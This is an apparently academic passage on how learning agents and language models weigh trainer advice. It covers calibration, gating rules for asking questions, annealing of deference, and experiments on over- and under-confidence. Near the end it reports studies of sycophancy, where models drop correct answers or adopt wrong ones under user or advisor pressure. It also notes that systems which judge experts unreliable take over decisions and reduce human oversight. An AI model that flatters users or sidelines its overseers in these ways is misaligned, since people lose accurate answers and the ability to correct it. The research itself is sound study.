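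With more than two actions, an agent can benefit from asking the trainer even when it would not benefit from letting the trainer decide. At the three-way junction described earlier, the agent and the trainer were each undecided between two exits, so handing over the decision would have gained the agent nothing. But multiplying their estimates singled out the one exit that both considered plausible.

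### Why the confidence must be calibrated

All these rules compare the agent's chance of being right with another number, so the agent has to know that chance. Da Silva and colleagues measure uncertainty as the variance of value estimates, with thresholds of 0.11 in the grid world and 0.1 in Pong. This variance is not a probability, so we can't compare 0.11 with a human's 90% chance of being right.

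An agent's reported confidence may not match how often it is right. Suppose the human is right 90% of the time, and an overconfident agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. The agent never asks, so it gives up twenty percentage points of accuracy and receives no answers that might have exposed the problem. If an underconfident agent instead reports 60% confidence but is right 95% of the time, it wastes the trainer's time by asking for advice it doesn't need, and it loses five percentage points of accuracy if it always complies.

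Small calibration errors often don't matter. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a wrong decision about whether to defer adds a loss of only the difference between the two parties' error rates, adjusted for the penalty for asking. An agent that is right 88% of the time but claims 92% will wrongly decline to ask a human who is right 90% of the time, which lowers its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

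If every head learns from the same misleading experience, the heads can all agree on a wrong estimate, and the agent stops asking because the variance is low. Da Silva and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by training each head on a different selection of the agent's experience.

Calibration is even harder for agents that take many steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on four language models in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A designer who checks only average calibration may therefore set a threshold that fails in those late steps.

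Lin and colleagues also show that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated about the task as a whole. For example, an agent might be right 90% of the time at each of ten steps. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps right 35% of the time. If a single misunderstanding at the start causes all its errors, it gets all ten right 90% of the time. Its confidence at each step is the same in both cases, but in the second case one question at the start could prevent every later error. Lin and colleagues argue that the probability of failure is not enough to decide whether to intervene, because we need to know whether a different action now would change the outcome.

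### Predicting what an answer would change

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a gate to address this question. They point out that an agent needs no advice in an unfamiliar state if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but that a small change in the estimates may reverse its choice even in a familiar state.

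Before asking, the agent predicts how likely each possible reply is, including a reply it can't use. For each reply, it works out what it would actually do, which may mean ignoring the advice. It then estimates how much reward each of these decisions would bring, averages the results, and subtracts the estimated reward for not asking:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{y} \hat{p}(y)\,V(d_y) - V(d_0)$$

Here *p̂*(*y*) is the predicted probability of reply *y*, *d_y* is the agent's decision after that reply, *d*₀ is its decision without asking, and *V* is the estimated reward. The agent asks only if

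$$\hat{\Delta} - \beta_t \ge c$$

where *c* is the price of a question and β*ₜ* is a safety margin for errors in the estimate. (This β*ₜ* has nothing to do with human rationality.) To set the margin, Shihab and colleagues copied the state of the simulator at many points, played on from each copy with and without a question, and measured how far the predicted gains were from the observed ones.

Once the reply arrives, what the agent spent to get it no longer matters. The agent uses a separate test to decide whether to follow the advice. For each action, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the action's value. The advised action passes if its lower bound is no more than a tolerance ε below the highest upper bound of any action, and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the action the agent would otherwise have taken. If the bounds are correct, an action that passes is at most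 ε worse than the best one.

For example, suppose ε is 2. The agent is about to explore left, which it values at 4, and the advisor recommends right, which it values at 5 with bounds of 4.5 and 5.5. The highest upper bound is 5.5, and right's lower bound is within 2 of it, so right passes the test and the agent follows the advice. If the agent had rarely gone right, the bounds might be 2 and 8. Right would then fail, because its lower bound is 6 below the highest upper bound. The test is therefore strictest early in training, when the agent has the least experience and could gain most from advice.

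Shihab and colleagues do not let a language model's reply change the agent's value estimates, because they have no reliable measure of how strong the evidence is. As a result, if the agent wrongly values left at 4 and right at 5 and is about to go right, a recommendation to go left always fails the second part of the test. Advice can replace an exploratory move or another action that the agent rates lower than the advised one, but it can't immediately correct the agent's mistaken preference.

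In a small artificial task where the informativeness of each reply was known exactly, an agent that revised its beliefs after each answer earned an average return of 0.620, compared with 0.566 for an agent that treated replies only as suggestions and 0.457 for one that never asked.

### Results with language-model advisors

The main experiments used two tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. In GoToObj the agent must walk to an object, and GoToLocal adds other objects to distract it. The advisors were two small language models, the 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each agent trained for 60 episodes and could ask at most 60 questions per episode. The table shows averages over 20 runs with the smaller advisor, and its question counts are totals for all 60 episodes.

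| Rule for asking | GoToObj, return | GoToObj, questions | GoToLocal, return | GoToLocal, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Value of advice, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Value of advice, with margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

On GoToObj, always asking was significantly worse than never asking, because the advisor's poor suggestions kept overriding an improving policy. Asking when uncertain was no better than never asking, and the agent accepted only 8% of the answers, compared with 78% with the full gate. The full gate raised the return by 0.029 ± 0.016 over never asking, with about 98% fewer questions than always asking. The larger advisor gave almost the same improvement, 0.030 ± 0.015, with 82 questions. The scores are still low, since the maximum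 return is about 1.

On GoToLocal, the full gate did not help with either advisor. Its return was slightly lower than that of never asking, though the difference was within the margin of error. The agent still asked roughly one question per episode, so the gate failed to detect that advice was useless in this task.

Shihab and colleagues tested whether the gate picked good moments to ask by comparing it with two simpler rules that asked the same number of questions, one at random times and the other as early as possible. In a new set of runs on GoToObj with the smaller advisor, the gate's return was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for random timing and 0.106 for early questions. The gate's advantage over random timing was statistically significant with the smaller advisor but disappeared with the larger one. The gate was not significantly better than early questions on either task with either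 advisor.

The experiments therefore support using the gate to choose how many questions to ask, but not when to ask them. Even the early schedule took its number of questions from the gate. Shihab and colleagues also tried fixed schedules of 25 to 150 questions on five tasks. The best number varied by task, and the gate's return was always within the margin of error of the best schedule's. However, on the two tasks where advice was least useful, the gate with the smaller advisor asked 157 and 224 questions, while the best schedules asked only 50 and 75.

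With the gate, the agent asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose. On GoToObj, it asked 4.2 questions per episode with no penalty, 0.6 with a penalty of 0.01 per question, and none with a penalty of 0.05. In an earlier experiment with a simplified version of the gate, an agent that asked when uncertain asked 57 questions per episode at every penalty level, because that rule ignores the penalty.

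The gate's error estimates were also poorly calibrated in the states where the agent expected to gain from asking. The margin was supposed to cover 90% of the errors, but in one check it covered 81% overall and only 47% in those states. Most of the states used to set the margin were easy ones in which the advice would have changed nothing. Setting a separate margin for the states where the agent expected to gain raised their coverage to 85%, but made no detectable difference to the return. A much larger margin would have guaranteed that every question was worth asking, but with that margin the agent never asked.

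The idea worked better in a simple artificial task where Shihab and colleagues could compute the exact value of each answer and use it to calibrate the gate. The gate achieved 47% of the gain that perfect advice would have given, with 0.12 questions per episode instead of 7.8 for always asking. The weaker results in BabyAI may therefore be due to the estimates rather than the rule.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

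To evaluate the decision to comply separately, Shihab and colleagues replaced half of the smaller advisor's usable replies with plausible but wrong actions. The agent carried out all of these wrong actions without the compliance test and slightly under half of them with it. However, with the test, the agent also rejected about a third of the unaltered advice.

The test's rejections did more harm than good. Switching the test off raised the return by 0.022 ± 0.022 on GoToObj and by 0.026 ± 0.015 on GoToLocal, but made no detectable difference when Shihab and colleagues left the replies unaltered.

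Whether such a test is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. At these rates, it blocks about 52% of the wrong actions and 35% of the right ones. If the advisor is right half the time, the test helps only if a wrong action loses more than about two thirds of what a right one gains. In BabyAI, a wrong move often wastes only a few steps. For a robot at the top of a flight of stairs, a wrong move could do far more harm than any good advice would do good, so the same test would be well worth using.

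A test can be so strict that it protects the agent from bad advice only by rejecting all advice. When Shihab and colleagues lowered the tolerance ε to 0.05, no advice could pass, and the agent stopped asking because it predicted that it would reject every answer. The test did not significantly improve the return at any of the five tolerances they tried.

### What carries over to human trainers

Asking and complying are separate decisions whether the advice comes from a person or a language model. Asking takes up a person's time, so the agent should ask only when the answer is likely to improve its decision. Once the person has answered, the time they spent is no reason to follow the advice. A trainer may also volunteer advice that the agent would not have asked for, and the agent should judge it the same way.

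The numbers are less likely to carry over. Always asking did badly in BabyAI because the advisors were poor, so the result is weak evidence about an agent with a skilled trainer. Nobody could answer 3,400 questions during a short training run, but 75 questions in 60 episodes would be feasible. The method for setting the margin is harder to reproduce with people because it requires copying the state of the task and playing it out several times, which is impossible for a real robot. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that without this method the margin is only a rule of thumb.

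People's accuracy can also change over the course of a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly identified 82.7% of healthy cases as healthy in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the attention checks. An agent that is right 78% of the time should defer to someone who is right 83% of the time, but should stop deferring if that person's accuracy falls to 72%.

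Mou and colleagues let the estimate of the expert's accuracy change over time. They trained a network that accounts for how far into the session the expert is and whether their recent answers were correct. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as three real annotators' had, this raised the accuracy of the combined system by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning each person's usual pattern. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

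The system can observe how well the expert is doing only when it defers to them. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it may not detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check. An agent may therefore have reason to ask a question that isn't worth asking for the current decision alone, because the answer also provides information about the trainer. Shihab and colleagues' gate does not account for this benefit.

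Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that judges its expert to be unreliable will take over more decisions, which reduces human oversight just when the system's own judgment might be wrong. They recommend that experts always be able to override the system. An override would be of little use if the agent then applied a compliance test to it like the one in BabyAI, which judges advice by the agent's own value estimates. Such a test makes sense if a reward defines success and the estimates have had time to become accurate. But if the human defines success, an order that fails the test may be the agent's best evidence that its estimates are wrong.

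## Reducing deference as the agent improves

Guidance is usually most useful early in training, so many designers start with a large influence weight and reduce it as the agent learns, a practice researchers call annealing. The rate of reduction is hard to choose because the designer has to set it before knowing how fast the agent will learn.

### Fading on a fixed schedule

The simplest case is control sharing, where *w* is the probability that the trainer's model chooses the action. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the designer multiplies it by 0.98 after every episode. The trainer's model then makes all the choices in the first episode, about half after 35 episodes, a tenth after 114 and one in a hundred after 228.

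Knox and Stone point out that control sharing is equivalent to the exploration strategy in policy reuse, a method that Fernando Fernández and Manuela Veloso published in 2006. In policy reuse, the advice comes from a policy the agent learned earlier for a different task. The probability of following this old policy shrinks with every step of an episode and resets when the next episode begins. If it starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per step, the agent is more likely than not to follow the old policy at each of the first 14 steps. The old policy can lead the agent to a promising part of the task, where the new policy takes over.

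DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, uses a similar mixture to train an agent that learns only by copying an expert. An agent trained only on the expert's runs has no examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to, so DAgger lets the agent act part of the time. In each round, a mixed policy takes the expert's action with some probability and the agent's action otherwise. The expert then gives the right action for every state visited, and the agent retrains on all the answers collected so far. The probability of taking the expert's action starts at 1, then either shrinks by a constant factor each round or drops to 0 after the first.

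In DAgger, the expert's control over actions decreases over training, but the expert still labels every state in the last round, and the agent still learns to match those labels. A designer can therefore give the agent full control over its actions while it still defers to the expert about which actions are right. This is useful if the human defines success.

### Fading where the trainer has not been lately

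A single weight for the whole task doesn't suit a trainer who comes and goes. If the trainer steps in halfway through training to correct the agent at one junction, the weight should rise there, but not in parts of the maze the trainer has never commented on. Knox and Stone built what they call an eligibility module to do this. It computes the influence weight afresh at every step:

$$w = c_s\,\frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{f}}{\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1}$$

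The vector **f** describes the agent's current situation as a set of features between 0 and 1. We can picture these features as overlapping patches on a map, each more active the closer the agent is to its centre. The vector **e** holds a trace for each patch, also between 0 and 1, which is high if the trainer recently trained the agent there. The fraction is an average of the traces in which the nearest patches count most, and the constant *c*ₛ is the largest weight the trainer can have.

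While the trainer is training the agent, each trace grows in proportion to how active its patch is:

$$e_i \leftarrow \min(1,\; e_i + a f_i)$$

Knox and Stone set *a* to 0.2. At every step without training, the module multiplies all the traces by a decay factor below 1.

Suppose the junction fully activates one patch and no others. Five steps of training there raise the patch's trace from 0 to 1. Knox and Stone set *c*ₛ to 2 for control sharing on mountain car, so after three steps *w* is 1.2 and the trainer's model has full control. Where the average trace is only 0.05, *w* is 0.1 and the agent makes 90% of the choices itself. With a decay factor of 0.999, the model would keep full control of the junction for about 690 steps after the trainer stopped, and its share would fall to 10% after about 3,000 steps.

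The gradual build-up is a compromise, because a trainer wants to see the agent respond quickly, but an agent that responds completely has to abandon what it has already learned from the reward. Knox and Stone also warn that control sharing can make training harder, because the agent switches between two policies and may take several good and bad actions before the trainer can react to any of them.

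They tested the module with action biasing and control sharing on mountain car and cart pole. Training began either in the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of learning from reward alone, and lasted 8 to 16 episodes. In every condition the agents collected more reward than SARSA(λ) alone. The advantage was smallest for control sharing on cart pole with a late start, where they still collected almost twice as much. However, each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

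Training from the first episode brought the most reward overall. Knox and Stone then tested whether agents whose training started later would have done better by discarding what they had learned when the trainer arrived. They compared periods of equal length, starting from the trainer's arrival. Agents with earlier experience did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they received fewer episodes of training.

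The module responds to how recently the trainer was active, not to how much the agent has learned since. The traces for places shrink even while the agent is away from them. If it returns to a place after 10,000 steps, the advice has lost nearly all its weight, although the agent's own estimate there is no better than before. Reducing a trace only when the agent revisits the place would avoid this.

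Knox and Stone also describe a method by Sridharan that gives the trainer's model more weight the more it agrees with the agent's policy. This protects the agent from a model that may be unreliable, but it also gives the advice the most influence when following it would change the agent's behavior least.

### Whether a schedule is necessary

An agent that multiplies its own policy by the trainer's, as in Advise, doesn't need a schedule for reducing deference if both policies are calibrated, because the agent's own evidence grows while the weight of each label from the trainer stays the same.

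The table uses the junction where right is worth 5 and left 4, with a standard deviation of 2.35 per visit, and a trainer with C = 0.8. It shows how often the agent's own estimates favour the better direction, and how confident a calibrated agent with that accuracy remains in its choice after the trainer contradicts it once.

| Visits to each direction | Agent's own accuracy | Confidence after one contrary label |
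|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

One contrary label changes the agent's choice until about the eighth visit, after which it only makes the agent less sure. Three contrary labels outweigh even thirty visits, so a trainer who keeps commenting can still change the agent's choice. If all three labels come from the same misconception, the agent defers for too long.

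With switching, control should pass to the agent when its accuracy exceeds the trainer's. For a trainer who is right 80% of the time, this again happens at about the eighth visit. The two methods therefore agree at a single junction but can differ over a whole maze. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time at half the junctions and 55% at the other half. Its average is 75%, so a designer who compares averages leaves the trainer in charge everywhere and gets 80% accuracy. If the agent decides at the first half and the trainer at the second, accuracy rises to 87.5%. A calibrated product achieves this without a handover rule, because it weighs the evidence separately at each junction.

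If the trainer hands control to the agent after three visits, the agent is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. Never handing over control keeps it at 80%, although it could have reached 99%. While the trainer keeps full control, the agent learns nothing about actions the trainer never chooses, so its accuracy may never exceed the trainer's. This is a good reason to reduce the trainer's control gradually, so that the agent makes some of its own choices early on.

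A fixed schedule doesn't adjust for how hard the task is. If the rewards at the junction vary twice as much, the agent needs about 32 visits to each direction instead of 8 to become as accurate as the trainer. A designer who reuses the easier junction's schedule switches to the agent's own estimates when they are right only 66% of the time. The methods compared with Advise lost their influence on the agent for the same reason in Griffith and colleagues' larger version of Frogger. In a run of 50,000 episodes, a weight that shrinks by 2% per episode falls below 1% of its starting value within 250 episodes, or 0.5% of the run.

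Schedules are still hard to beat when advice is scarce and mostly useful early. Shihab and colleagues' gate, for instance, did no better than asking the same number of questions as early as possible.

### Withdrawing advice from language models

Much of the evidence from 2026 about when to withdraw advice comes from training language models. In these experiments, the advisor, called the teacher, is another model or its stored outputs, not a person, so it does not tire or change its mind. A program can also compute the reward for the tasks.

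Some of this work still relies on a fixed schedule. *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) let a 7-billion-parameter model consult a 32-billion-parameter advisor while it practised mathematics problems. At training step *s*, the agent received each reply with probability 1/*s*, so it received about one in ten replies at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. If an agent asks equally often throughout, about half of the replies it receives in the first 100 steps arrive in the first seven.

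After training, the agent worked alone and averaged 64.07 on three sets of competition problems, compared with 59.16 for an agent trained without advice. Temporary advice helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. When the advisors were copies of the agent's own starting model, the average was 58.85, so advice from a source with the same knowledge brought no gain.

*Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a schedule with a test of competence. The agent makes eight attempts at each mathematics problem and learns by comparing their rewards. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the agent would learn nothing, so the method replaces one of the failures with a stored correct solution from a larger model.

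The gate estimates the agent's chance of success as (1 + successes)/(2 + attempts), which is 0.1 for no successes in eight attempts and 0.2 for one. It lets advice through when the estimate is below a threshold, which falls smoothly from 0.15 to 0.05 during training. At the default setting, only complete failure lets advice through, and the estimate is never below 0.1, so the falling threshold has no effect until it reaches 0.1. The advice then stops altogether, at a point the designer chose in advance.

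Wu and colleagues tested the parts by adding them to an existing method that already puts one stored solution into every group of attempts. That method averaged 24.87 on six benchmarks. Replacing the worst attempt in every group lowered the average to 23.80, but replacing it only when every attempt in the group failed raised the average to 28.90. Adding the timer then lowered it to 27.64, but each figure comes from a single run, so this drop is not good evidence that the timer does harm. The researchers use 28.90, the average without the timer, as their main result for this method.

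The stated reason for the timer is stability. In longer training runs without it, the agent's outputs became steadily more random, the share of problems with an inserted solution rose towards 100%, and training collapsed. With any gate that opens on failure, advice that makes training unstable causes the agent to fail more often and so receive still more advice.

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions by comparing an advisor's answers directly with the agent's own. Each question has one stored answer from the advisor, and the agent learns from that answer only if it earns a strictly higher reward than the best of the agent's current answers. As the agent improves, more stored answers fail this test, so the agent defers less without a preset schedule.

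This is a demanding test. A stored answer that is better than 80% of the answers the agent would give to the same question beats all eight of the agent's attempts only 17% of the time. So the rule usually drops advice that is still better than the agent's typical answer, because the agent already has a better example of its own to learn from.

On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the agent scored 65.4 with this rule and 59.8 when it learned from reward alone. When Chen and colleagues kept every stored answer throughout training, the agent scored 52.7, close to the advisor's own 51.9. Comparing the stored answer with the agent's average or worst attempt keeps advice for longer, and it made the agent's progress level off earlier and at a lower score. Stored answers stayed in use for longer with a stronger advisor, but nearly all of them had been dropped by the end of training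 with either advisor. The final scores were similar, at 67.2 with a strong advisor and 66.0 with a weak one.

### Removing the advisor at the right time

*RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the advisor for the whole task at once. The advisor is the same size as the agent but has access to written instructions about useful skills, and has learned to apply them through its own training. The agent works without the instructions, learning from the reward and by moving its probabilities towards the advisor's.

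The agent stops taking advice only when the gap between its probabilities and the advisor's has stopped shrinking and its recent success rate is at least 90% of the advisor's. The success-rate condition prevents a chance fluctuation early in training from ending the advice too soon.

Yu and colleagues justify the first condition with a short calculation. Let *g* be the direction of change that raises the reward fastest, and *h* the direction that widens the gap to the advisor fastest. With a weight λ on imitation, each small update moves the agent in the direction *g* − λ*h*. The reward and the gap then change at these rates:

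$$\text{reward: } \lVert g\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g\cdot h \qquad\qquad \text{gap: } g\cdot h - \lambda \lVert h\rVert^2$$

If *g*·*h* is negative, becoming more like the advisor also raises the reward. If the gap has stopped shrinking, its rate of change is zero or more, so *g*·*h* cannot be negative. Imitation then either slows the agent down or, if *h* is close to zero, no longer teaches it anything.

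They tested the rule on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The table combines results from their experiments in which a 3-billion-parameter agent trained for 150 steps. The advisor's own success rate was 79.7%.

| Advisor removed at step | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 75.0% |
| 50 | 89.0% |
| 55 | 90.6% |
| 60 (the standard rule) | 93.8% |
| 65 | 89.1% |
| 75 | 91.4% |
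| 95 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 89.0% |
| Never | 82.8% |

Agents that had the advisor for part of training did better than those that had it throughout or not at all. The evidence for removing the advisor at any particular step is much weaker. There were 128 test tasks, so the difference between 93.8% and 89.0% is six tasks, and the results between steps 50 and 100 show no clear trend. The entry for step 100 is also puzzling because it comes from a version without the success-rate condition, and dropping a condition cannot delay the removal within the same run. The runs must therefore have differed in some other way as well.

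A broad range of acceptable handover times is consistent with the junction example, where handing over slightly early or late does little harm because the trainer and agent are then about equally accurate. Such a range also makes a fixed handover step somewhat more plausible, but the step at which the gap stopped shrinking ranged from 50 to 90 across models and tasks, and a linear schedule gave less stable training and a lower final success rate than the adaptive rule.

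Yu and colleagues also brought the advisor back at step 90, after removing it at step 60. This did not help, and the agent that continued alone finished ahead.

### Overtaking the advisor and falling back

An agent that has only partly copied its advisor can outperform it, though a perfect copy can't. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Beyond the Teacher* with agents that learned only by imitation, practising tasks while matching the probabilities of a larger advisor model at each decision. On ALFWorld, one agent's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% by the end, still above its advisor's 68.9%.

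They explain the rise and fall with a model of a task that requires two correct decisions. The advisor gets each one right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time. The agent starts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, which gives a success rate of 9.9%. Imitation pulls each of the agent's probabilities *p* towards the advisor's probability *q*:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \lambda_i\, p_i(1-p_i)(q_i-p_i)$$

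In the example, λ is 0.025 for the agent's strong decision and 1 for its weak one. The weak decision therefore improves to nearly 0.83 while the strong one is still close to 0.99, and success peaks at 82.0%. Imitation then slowly lowers the strong decision to 0.83 too, and success falls back towards 68.9%. A designer who monitors only how well the agent imitates the advisor sees steady progress, even after success starts to fall. Zhong and colleagues chose the two values of λ for illustration and did not fit them to data.

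The same example shows why comparing overall success rates can be a mistake. Initially, the agent succeeds 9.9% of the time and the advisor 68.9%, so a handover rule based on these averages leaves the advisor in charge of both decisions. If the agent made the first decision and the advisor the second, they would succeed 0.99 × 0.83 = 82% of the time from the start.

In the real experiments, stopping when the agent caught up with its advisor gave 78.2% for this agent, against a peak of 82.8%, and 79.8% for one from another model family, against a peak of 86.1%. These agents stopped learning altogether at that point, whereas Yu and colleagues' agents kept learning from the reward, so the comparison is weak evidence about Yu and colleagues' rule.

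No single stopping time would have kept all the gains. Success on tasks that involved looking at an object under a lamp peaked at 74.2% at update 15 and then fell to 28.0%, while success on heating or cooling tasks peaked at update 30 and held steady.

Zhong and colleagues therefore reduce deference decision by decision. If an attempt succeeded and the advisor gives one of its actions a lower probability than the agent does, the agent ignores the advisor on that action. A second rule pushes the action's probability back up if it falls below 0.5. The agent still imitates the advisor everywhere else. With both rules, the two agents finished at 88.9% and 91.0%, above their previous peaks, and most of the gain came from ignoring the advisor on those actions. However, the method protects actions in a successful attempt even if they contributed nothing to the success.

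### Measuring when the agent is ready

A robot or car needs a signal that the designer can measure during training without too many accidents. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the rate of takeovers. Their agent learns to change lanes in a simulator, with a policy trained on a simpler driving task as its advisor. If the agent gets too close to another vehicle, a safety cost rises, and once the cost exceeds a threshold, the advisor drives for the rest of the episode. After each round of training, the threshold changes according to

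$$\text{new threshold} = \text{old threshold} + 0.5 \times (\text{reference rate} - \text{recent takeover rate})$$

within fixed limits. If the reference rate is 10% and the advisor has recently been in control 6% of the time, the threshold rises by 0.02, and the agent can take slightly more risk before the advisor steps in.

Compared with a standard method for learning under safety constraints, the adjustable-threshold method reduced crashes by 75% and raised the average speed by 6.9%. The standard method had no advisor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustable threshold. The takeover rate is also a flawed measure of the agent's progress, because a higher threshold lowers the rate even if the agent drives no better, and the lower rate then raises the threshold again. A designer could avoid this by judging the agent on how often it exceeds a fixed safety limit.

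Measuring accuracy directly takes many trials. To be reasonably sure that an agent with a true accuracy of 85% is better than a trainer known to be right 80% of the time, a designer must test it on about 200 decisions with known answers. Running that many tests is easy in a simulator but slow with a real robot.

Most of the signals from language-model training are unavailable when the trainer is human. A person can't state a probability for every possible action, and few would watch eight attempts at every problem. But a designer can record how often the agent and the trainer choose differently, which resembles the gap that Yu and colleagues measure. If there are two actions, the trainer is right 80% of the time, and the agent's mistakes are independent of the trainer's, they disagree in 50% of cases when the agent is guessing and 32% when it is as accurate as the trainer. When the agent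 is always right, they still disagree in 20% of cases, and every disagreement is the trainer's mistake.

The disagreement rate alone doesn't show who is wrong, so the designer also needs a measure of success, like the second condition in Yu and colleagues' rule. If a reward measures success, the agent can stop deferring once it does better alone. If the human defines success, the designer has no separate reward for checking the last 20%. Milli and colleagues propose an initial period of obedience in that case, but its purpose is to let the agent test its assumptions about the human before relying on them.

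## How language models weigh advice against their own answers

In the methods described so far, a designer sets how strongly advice counts through a formula, a schedule or a gate. A language model has no such setting for when someone objects to its answer. How much it defers is a by-product of its training, so researchers have to measure it by giving the model advice and recording how its answer changes.

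### What a contradiction should do

Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and a source that is right 70% of the time gives the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is right should fall to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.225}{0.400} \approx 0.56$$

The model should keep its answer but become much less sure of it, with its confidence falling by about 19 percentage points. If the source had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen by only 12.5 points, to 87.5%. A model that changes its confidence more after criticism than after agreement is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, and each change needs its own benchmark. As in Advise, the calculation assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated and that the model and the source make independent mistakes.

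### Too stubborn and too easily moved

In ordinary conversation, nobody knows these probabilities. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) therefore ran an experiment that supplied them, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answer letters, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.

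A second prompt then either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described an advisor, another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advisor had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer that the prompt concealed. The researchers invented this advisor and chose its answers to suit each condition. The design relies on a language model having no record of its first answer unless the prompt contains it. It would not work with people, who remember what they have just answered.

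Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when the prompt displayed that answer and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it. When the answer was displayed, the model changed it only if the advisor disagreed. After disagreement, it changed 39.2% of displayed answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Displaying the answer also made the model more confident in it, although this added no evidence. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. When the researchers displayed a wrong answer to a very easy question as the model's own, the model usually changed it, so it was not simply copying what the prompt displayed.

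Gemma 3 12B gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the advisor's accuracy. When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time at any confidence below 0.77 if the advisor's stated accuracy was 50%, below 0.92 if it was 60%, and below 0.96 if it was 70%. It therefore treated advice that was no better than chance as if it were right 77% of the time. This has the same effect as setting C much too high in Advise.

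Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule would have produced, so a ratio of 1 would be ideal. The table shows the average ratios when the first answer was hidden.

| Model | Advisor disagrees | Advisor agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

If the model in the first example overreacted by a factor of 2.58, its confidence would fall from 75% to about 27% instead of 56%, and it would switch to the answer that is probably wrong. When the first answer was shown, Gemma 3 12B still overreacted by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from showing it.

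A model can give too much weight to both its own answer and advice that contradicts it, and the two errors can cancel out in its average confidence. Gemma 3 27B was 14 percentage points overconfident when the prompt displayed its answer without advice, and 34 points underconfident when the prompt hid its answer and contradicted it. When the prompt displayed the answer and contradicted it, the model's average confidence was within one point of the benchmark. So average confidence close to the benchmark does not prove that a model gives the right weight to either its own answer or the advice.

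The researchers told the model in the prompt that the advisor had trained on the same data, which suggests that their mistakes would overlap. If so, the model's confidence in the first example should fall to somewhere above 56%, and the benchmark may understate the overreaction. The researchers also tested o1-preview, which stuck to displayed answers but did not provide the probabilities needed to measure its confidence, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which did not follow advice at all. Newer models have replaced all five.

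Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's answer probabilities follow correctness, while the confidence it states in words is closer to a measure of how ready it is to commit to an answer. Asking a model how sure it is would therefore not have been equivalent to measuring its answer probabilities.

### When the user is wrong

Researchers call a model's excessive deference to its user "sycophancy". According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), chat models in earlier studies dropped 10% to 80% of their correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". A common explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to give answers that people will approve of.

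In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and they did so more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that yielding to a mistaken user is largely ordinary updating that gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

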